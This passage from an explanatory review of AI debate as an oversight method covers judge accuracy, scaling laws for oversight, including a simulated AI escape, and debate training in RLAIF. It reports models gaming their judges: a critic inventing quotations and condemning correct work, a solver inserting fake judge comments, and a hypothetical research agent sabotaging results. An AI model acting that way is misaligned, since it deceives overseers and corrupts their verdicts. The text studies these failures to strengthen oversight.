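| Simultaneous debate | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.39 |

The truthful speaker wins the same confidence in the second and fourth rows, but lying pays much less in a debate.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models, some with calculators, as speakers. They used a different scale, on which the score is twice the gap between p_T and p_F, with a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on its format, while the judge scored 1.24 alone and 1.23 after a single one-sided argument. Debate therefore widened the gap between the judge's belief in truths and in falsehoods from about 62 percentage points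 to between 68 and 71. The researchers describe the experiment as small and demonstrative.

Consultancy, where the judge could question the speaker, scored only 0.28 to 0.37. The researchers conclude that questioning made the judge easier to manipulate. But they had also told the consultants, unlike the other speakers, that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, which may explain part of the difference.

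The measure relies on models that lie convincingly when told to, and an average can hide a rare lie that does great damage. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases as well.

No measure helps if the answer key is wrong. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako on a popular set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of the solutions marked wrong after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced this to faults in the tasks, and an automated review later flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task was to list the dates in a range, including both the first and last day. There are ten dates from 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten and the judge agreed with them, which was scored as a mistake.

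### When the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the overseer falls further behind. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has rating E_G and its opponent E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer with an equal rating wins half the time. One that is 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one that is 400 points behind wins 9%.

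Researchers rated each model separately as an overseer and as an opponent in four games, then compared these ratings with its general ability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots. In debates about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at defeating the judge when they debated. The results were similar in debates about hidden stories and formal logic, but on a fourth set of questions, ratings in both roles changed little with ability. In a game about hiding malicious code in programs, by contrast, extra ability helped attackers more than it helped the models trying to catch them.

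Engels and colleagues then used lines fitted to these ratings to study a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Adding steps makes the gap at each step smaller, but oversight has to succeed at every step, so three steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 73% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimate that the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time with debate. The estimates for the other games are 13.5% for Mafia, a party game about hidden identities, 10.0% for the malicious code and 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI to escape. All four estimates fall as the gap grows.

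These are predictions from the fitted lines, and nobody has run such a chain. Debate's lead may also be partly because the right answer is easier to guess. A judge who picks one of two sides at random is right half the time, whereas the villagers in Mafia have to find one culprit among six players.

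## What happens when debaters are trained to win before a judge who makes mistakes?

In the debate experiments described so far, nobody trained the debaters to win. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a training method, with the judge's verdict as the reward. Training makes whatever wins more common, so if the judge makes mistakes, debaters may learn to exploit them instead of learning to be right. Researchers call this judge hacking.

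### Best play and learned play

The theorems about debate show that the true answer wins if both debaters play well enough and the judge checks small steps correctly. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee that debaters will learn to play that well. A model tries various responses, the judge rewards some of them, and training makes those responses more likely. A strategy that the model never tries earns no reward, however good it is. The opponent is usually learning too, so the best reply keeps changing.

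*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows how learning can fail even in a tiny debate. A Proposer and a Responder repeatedly face the same yes-or-no question. The Proposer gives an answer and one of two arguments. One argument is conclusive, so the judge gives the right answer whatever the Responder replies. If the Proposer uses the other argument, the judge adopts whichever answer the Responder recommends. The debaters don't know the right answer or which argument is conclusive.

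Suppose the Responder always recommends the answer the Proposer has just given. This strategy is useless, but it is optimal in the sense that it minimizes the Responder's worst-case losses. Every Responder loses every round against a perfect Proposer, so all strategies have the same worst case. Now suppose the Proposer instead picks an answer and an argument at random and changes them only after losing. With probability 1/4, it starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument. The Responder agrees, so the judge does too, and the Proposer repeats the wrong answer in every later round. The expected number of mistakes over T rounds is therefore at least T/4.

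A Responder that always recommends the opposite answer prevents this. The Proposer then loses with every combination except the right answer and the conclusive argument. It finds that combination after an average of 1.5 failed attempts. The conclusive argument was also available against the first Responder, but nothing ensured that the Proposer would find it. Lechner and colleagues get the Responder to oppose every answer by counting only the losses it could have avoided, a quantity called regret.

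### Early training experiments

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan trained models to debate but found no significant gain in judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first such gain. Its debaters argued over questions about QuALITY stories. Each question had two possible answers, and debaters had to defend the wrong one half the time. The result suggests that training can make debaters more useful to a judge. It does not show whether training makes a model's own answers more accurate, because the experimenters assigned each debater an answer to defend.

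Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau let the model choose its answer in a 2026 experiment. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe this experiment as similar to their own. A proposer solved competition mathematics problems, a critic attacked each solution, and a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged it. The proposer and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B.

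The proposer became more accurate, and with the weak judge its accuracy ended between that of a model trained without a critic and that of a model trained with the answer key. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions. Each procedure was run only once, so these results are mainly illustrative.

The proposer improved while the judge got worse because training depends on how much more reward right solutions earn than wrong ones. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and later, under pressure from the critic, only 30% and 10%. Right solutions would then earn three times as much reward as wrong ones, so training would still favour them. But anyone who relied on the verdicts would reject 70% of the right solutions.

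### Debate compared with ordinary AI feedback

Kenton and colleagues asked whether a critic can protect a judge against reward hacking, where the model being trained learns to earn high scores without doing the task well. They started with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model judge scores another model's output and the score is the reward. Developers can use RLAIF when no automatic check covers everything they want. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title as the paper, give the example of a coding agent, whose code should be maintainable as well as pass tests.

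The researchers trained a single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticizes her solution. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The judge solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was r, the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was 1 − r. The RLAIF comparison had no Bob, and the judge read only Alice's solution. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results, except in a separate run that rewarded Alice directly for right answers.

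| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between ordinary AI feedback and the answer key, but the gain was only 2.1 percentage points. It made a larger difference after Alice's accuracy peaked. With a critic, her accuracy stayed near that peak, whereas without one it fell while her reward kept rising. This matters because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

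Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient. If the judge accepts w right solutions and rejects x, and accepts y wrong solutions and rejects z, then

MCC = (wz − xy) / √((w + x)(y + z)(w + y)(x + z))

The coefficient is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It fell steadily in the run without a critic but took much longer to fall in the debates.

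In the run without a critic, Alice learned to sound authoritative, to declare problems flawed, and to add remarks that posed as comments by the judge or a critic. These fake comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debates, Alice's solutions from late in training did not show the same behaviour, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

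To check whether the debaters had stopped learning, the researchers also paired versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different points in training. Win rates alone cannot show this, because they may stay the same when both players improve together. Later versions of Alice beat earlier ones until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob stopped improving at about 25%. The players did not seem to be cycling through tricks, and Kenton and colleagues do not know why they stopped short of the accuracy that the answer key made possible.

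### A weaker judge and a dishonest start

To make the judge weaker, the researchers turned off its hidden reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts were least reliable without a critic, more reliable with one, and most reliable when Alice could also reply to the critique. With that reply, Alice was almost as accurate as she had been under the stronger judge with a critique alone. The reply had made no difference under the stronger judge, which fits the earlier finding that a single critique is often enough to decide the question when the judge can check it.

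The content of these debates was less encouraging. Bob often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from Alice's solution, and the weak judge was easily swayed. When Alice could reply, she used capital letters and made accusations, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics.

In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Training largely undid this because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. With the weak judge, her accuracy reached that level even when Bob was also told to mislead, but the judge's verdicts were worse because Bob kept inventing errors. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild stress test. An instruction is probably much easier to unlearn than a dishonest habit a model learned in training.

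### What the critic learns

Bob's reward depended only on persuading the judge that Alice was wrong. He was supposed to confirm correct solutions under some versions of his instructions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely did, whichever instructions he had. Sometimes he pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, and sometimes he quibbled about the wording of the problem. When a critic objects to almost everything, the judge learns very little from the fact that he objected, so she has to check the content of the objection.

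The favourable results also depend on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost all problems, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

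Even a critic that can tell whether a solution is correct may fail to convince the judge. The researchers kept the solutions fixed and used the answer key to train Bob in two further ways. He learned to classify solutions well when they rewarded him for doing so correctly, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

The judge's task may be part of the difficulty. She had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and a flawed solution can still end in the right answer. So even if Bob points out a real flaw, she may have to solve the problem herself to reach a verdict. In theory, debate spares her that work by leaving her a single step to check.

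It is still unclear how much it helps to train the critic. In preliminary runs, critics that did not learn alongside Alice did no better than ordinary RLAIF, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that training both players together is essential. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) suggests otherwise. The study imitated training by generating several versions of each statement and selecting among them. Selecting from ten versions was enough to raise accuracy by 20% to 40%, and in some cases to produce judge hacking. According to Kenton and colleagues, the study found that critiques improved accuracy but that optimizing the critic added little. Selection can only find behaviour that the model already produces fairly often, so it may miss what a long training run would discover.

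Another way to discourage invented flaws is to check the criticism too. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a system that writes mathematical proofs and a verifier that looks for problems in them. A second check, called meta-verification, tests whether the problems the verifier reports are real. The developers say this greatly reduced the number of invented problems. Training alternates between improving the verifier and using it to improve the proof writer, so the judge does not stay fixed while the writer learns to fool it. The system did well on competition mathematics. Unlike in debate, however, the verifier does not win by defeating the writer, so the system's success does not show what would happen if it did.

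### A failed attempt at prover-estimator debate

Training can also fail because the debaters learn almost nothing. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) built a trainable version of the prover-estimator protocol, in which one model breaks a claim into sub-claims and another estimates how likely each is to be true. Both started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model. The two models debated answers to questions about QuALITY stories, and larger commercial models judged the final sub-claims.

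The estimator learned after every batch of debates from its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 or 0). A perfect estimator scores 0, and one that always outputs 50% scores 0.25. The prover learned once every five batches from a reward that encouraged it to find sub-claims the estimator had misjudged.

Neither the estimator nor the prover improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed during training. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator put every probability near 50% even though it had access to the story.

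Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the agents converged on degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or carry no information. Their measurements fit a simpler description, that the prover failed to learn. They argue that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale, but they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among the limitations. They did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol addresses. The experiment shows that a game's soundness does not ensure that its players learn to play it well, but it gives little evidence about how capable models would play.

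### How many mistakes learning requires

Lechner and colleagues treat debate as a form of online learning, in which a learner answers a sequence of questions and tries to make few mistakes in total. In each round, the Proposer predicts the answer to a question, and the debaters exchange arguments. The judge's verdict on that exchange is the only feedback, and nobody tells the debaters whether the prediction was right. They know a set of rules that the judge might be following and have to work out what her verdicts imply.

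Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension, d, for debaters who work together and don't randomize. The definition uses a tree of every possible run, in which an adversary picks the hardest questions and any verdicts that fit at least one possible judge. The dimension d is the number of mistakes the adversary can force. Lechner and colleagues prove that a suitable strategy never makes more than d mistakes.

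In another example, cooperation succeeds and opposition can fail. One special question has an unknown answer, which the judge reveals whatever the debaters argue. The debaters know that the answer to every other question is 0, but the Proposer still loses some of those debates because it has to guess which argument will work. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, on the special question. An opposed Proposer that aims only to limit its worst-case regret can't keep that regret below half the number of rounds, and guessing at random every time the special question comes up is no worse by that standard. If the special question comes up in every round, a Proposer that guesses this way is wrong half the time forever.

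The paper's introduction describes this as a case where opposed debaters cannot learn. The example shows only that the objective allows them to fail to learn, because a Proposer that remembers the verdict on the special question has the same worst-case regret and makes at most one mistake. The cooperating debaters also both want to find the truth, which a developer overseeing an untrusted model cannot assume.

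### When a few wrong verdicts do great harm

Wrong verdicts can make learning much harder. Suppose the debaters face the same question repeatedly. If the answer is "no", no argument gets a "yes" from the judge. If the answer is "yes", exactly one of 40 possible arguments gets a "yes". The debaters can try two arguments per round, so they can try all 40 in 20 rounds. If they alternate between predicting "yes" and "no" in those rounds, they make ten mistakes and then know the answer.

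Now suppose the judge can make five errors, and an adversary chooses when. The adversary makes the judge reject the one convincing argument the first five times the debaters try it. Until the judge accepts it, the debaters can't tell it from an unconvincing argument, so they have to try each argument six times to be sure. Lechner and colleagues prove that the expected number of mistakes is at least 49.75, compared with ten if the judge is reliable.

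In general, if d mistakes are enough when the judge makes no errors, k wrong verdicts can force on the order of dk mistakes. The proof covers cooperating debaters, who also have a strategy that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average. This strategy runs 4k copies of the learner and predicts whatever most of them predict, so a few misled copies cannot decide the outcome.

In ordinary online learning, somebody tells the learner the right answer after each prediction. If k of those answers are wrong, the number of mistakes is at most

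k + O(√(kL) + L)

where L, the Littlestone dimension, plays the part of d, and O leaves out constant factors. If L and d are both 10 and there are 100 wrong answers, this comes to roughly 100 + 32 + 10 = 142 mistakes, ignoring the constants. The debate result allows about 1,000. As k grows, ordinary learning approaches one mistake per wrong answer, whereas debaters may make ten for every wrong verdict. A wrong verdict hurts them more because it can hide the only argument that would have shown them the answer.

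The adversary in this proof places each error where it does the most damage. Lechner and colleagues have another example in which the timing of the errors is random. Debaters who choose their arguments at random get a correct verdict three times out of four, and by following the majority of past verdicts they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long the debates continue. Then the judge starts giving the wrong answer in a random third of the rounds. The share of correct verdicts falls to

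2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2

so the verdicts contain no information and the debaters never learn. The errors come at random moments, but they always point away from the truth.

### Errors that repetition cannot remove

A judge who makes a random error might not repeat it if she considered the same debate again. She makes a systematic error, such as trusting long answers, every time the same features appear. The table compares three judges who each give a wrong verdict 20% of the time, and shows how often the majority of each judge's votes is wrong when she votes repeatedly on the same debate.

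| How the judge makes mistakes | 1 vote | 3 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each vote has a 20% chance of being wrong | 20% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Always wrong on one debate in ten, and wrong in one vote out of nine on the rest | 20% | 13.1% | 10.1% |
| Always wrong on one debate in five, and right on the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Judging the same debate repeatedly and taking the majority vote removes random error but leaves systematic error. It can also make a wrong verdict more likely. If a judge has a 60% chance of being wrong about a particular debate, the majority of nine independent votes is wrong 73% of the time.

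Training makes a judge's systematic errors more common because it rewards debaters for finding them. Suppose a dishonest debater can choose among 100 arguments, and the judge always rejects 99 of them and always accepts one. If the debater picks at random, the judge is wrong 1% of the time. Once the debater has learned which argument wins, it uses that argument every time and the judge is always wrong. If the judge instead accepted each argument at random 1% of the time, no argument would be better than another, and the error rate would stay at 1%.

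Kenton and colleagues' experiment fits this account. They averaged eight votes on every solution, which should have removed much of the random error, yet Alice still learned to fool a judge who had no help from a critic.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested whether small language models could recognize correct answers. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time. Three independent judges as accurate as the best one would have reached about 97% by majority vote. *SLMJury* attributes the difference to the best judges sharing most of their mistakes.

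According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) reached a similar conclusion through theoretical argument. They argue that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce this risk, but that a larger jury does not help if its members share a bias. Carro and colleagues' own results are consistent with the point about shared bias, since panels made up of copies of one model kept the majority's mistaken belief when they voted. But the debaters in those experiments defended fixed statements and could not search for claims that would fool the panel.

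That search matters because a jury can be reliable on average and still have weak spots. Suppose three judges each consistently misjudge 20% of claims, and their blind spots are independent. A majority of them then misjudges 10.4% of claims. A debater who can steer the discussion may steer it to those claims. In prover-estimator debate, for example, Alice picks the sub-claim that the debate turns to next. Diversity among the judges leaves fewer claims that most of them get wrong, but a guarantee would require that she cannot reach any of those claims.

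### What a safety case needs beyond the game

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving sketched one based on debate in 2025. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, perhaps by reporting false results. As Guan and Hou point out, the sketch proposes training a model by debate but does not test the idea. It depends on four claims:

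1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest once it is in use.
4. The company can tolerate some errors where it uses the agent.

The training experiments are most relevant to whether agents become good at the game. Alice and Bob improved but stopped short of the level that the answer key showed was possible, while Guan and Hou's models barely improved. Nobody tested an agent that resists training. Such an agent could never try the honest strategies that would earn a reward, so training could not reinforce them. The sketch therefore requires guarantees that training explores enough of the possible strategies, which none of these experiments provides.

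Judge hacking, such as Bob's use of bluffs and invented quotations to sway the weak judge, is evidence against the claim that skill at the game implies honesty. Alice's accuracy supports the claim, but only for mathematics problems with a definite final answer. The claim also requires that people judge the final questions correctly and that true answers have arguments the judge can follow, so obfuscated arguments could undermine it too. The debaters must also be willing to expose each other's flaws. Two copies of a model might do better in the long run by ignoring them, and a debater that never tries exposing its opponent would not learn that doing so wins.

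The sketch relies on continued training, after the company starts using the agent, to keep it honest. No experiment here tracked a trained debater in real work. The nearest evidence is that Alice's accuracy held steady over many training steps, on problems much like those she had trained on.

Whether the company can tolerate errors depends on the work. If each of an agent's reports independently has a 1% chance of being dishonest, a project that uses 100 of them has a 63% chance of including at least one dishonest report. This may be acceptable if other researchers repeat each important result before anyone relies on it. If one dishonest report could lead the company to release a dangerous system, 1% is far too high, and a higher average score in the debate game would not fix that.
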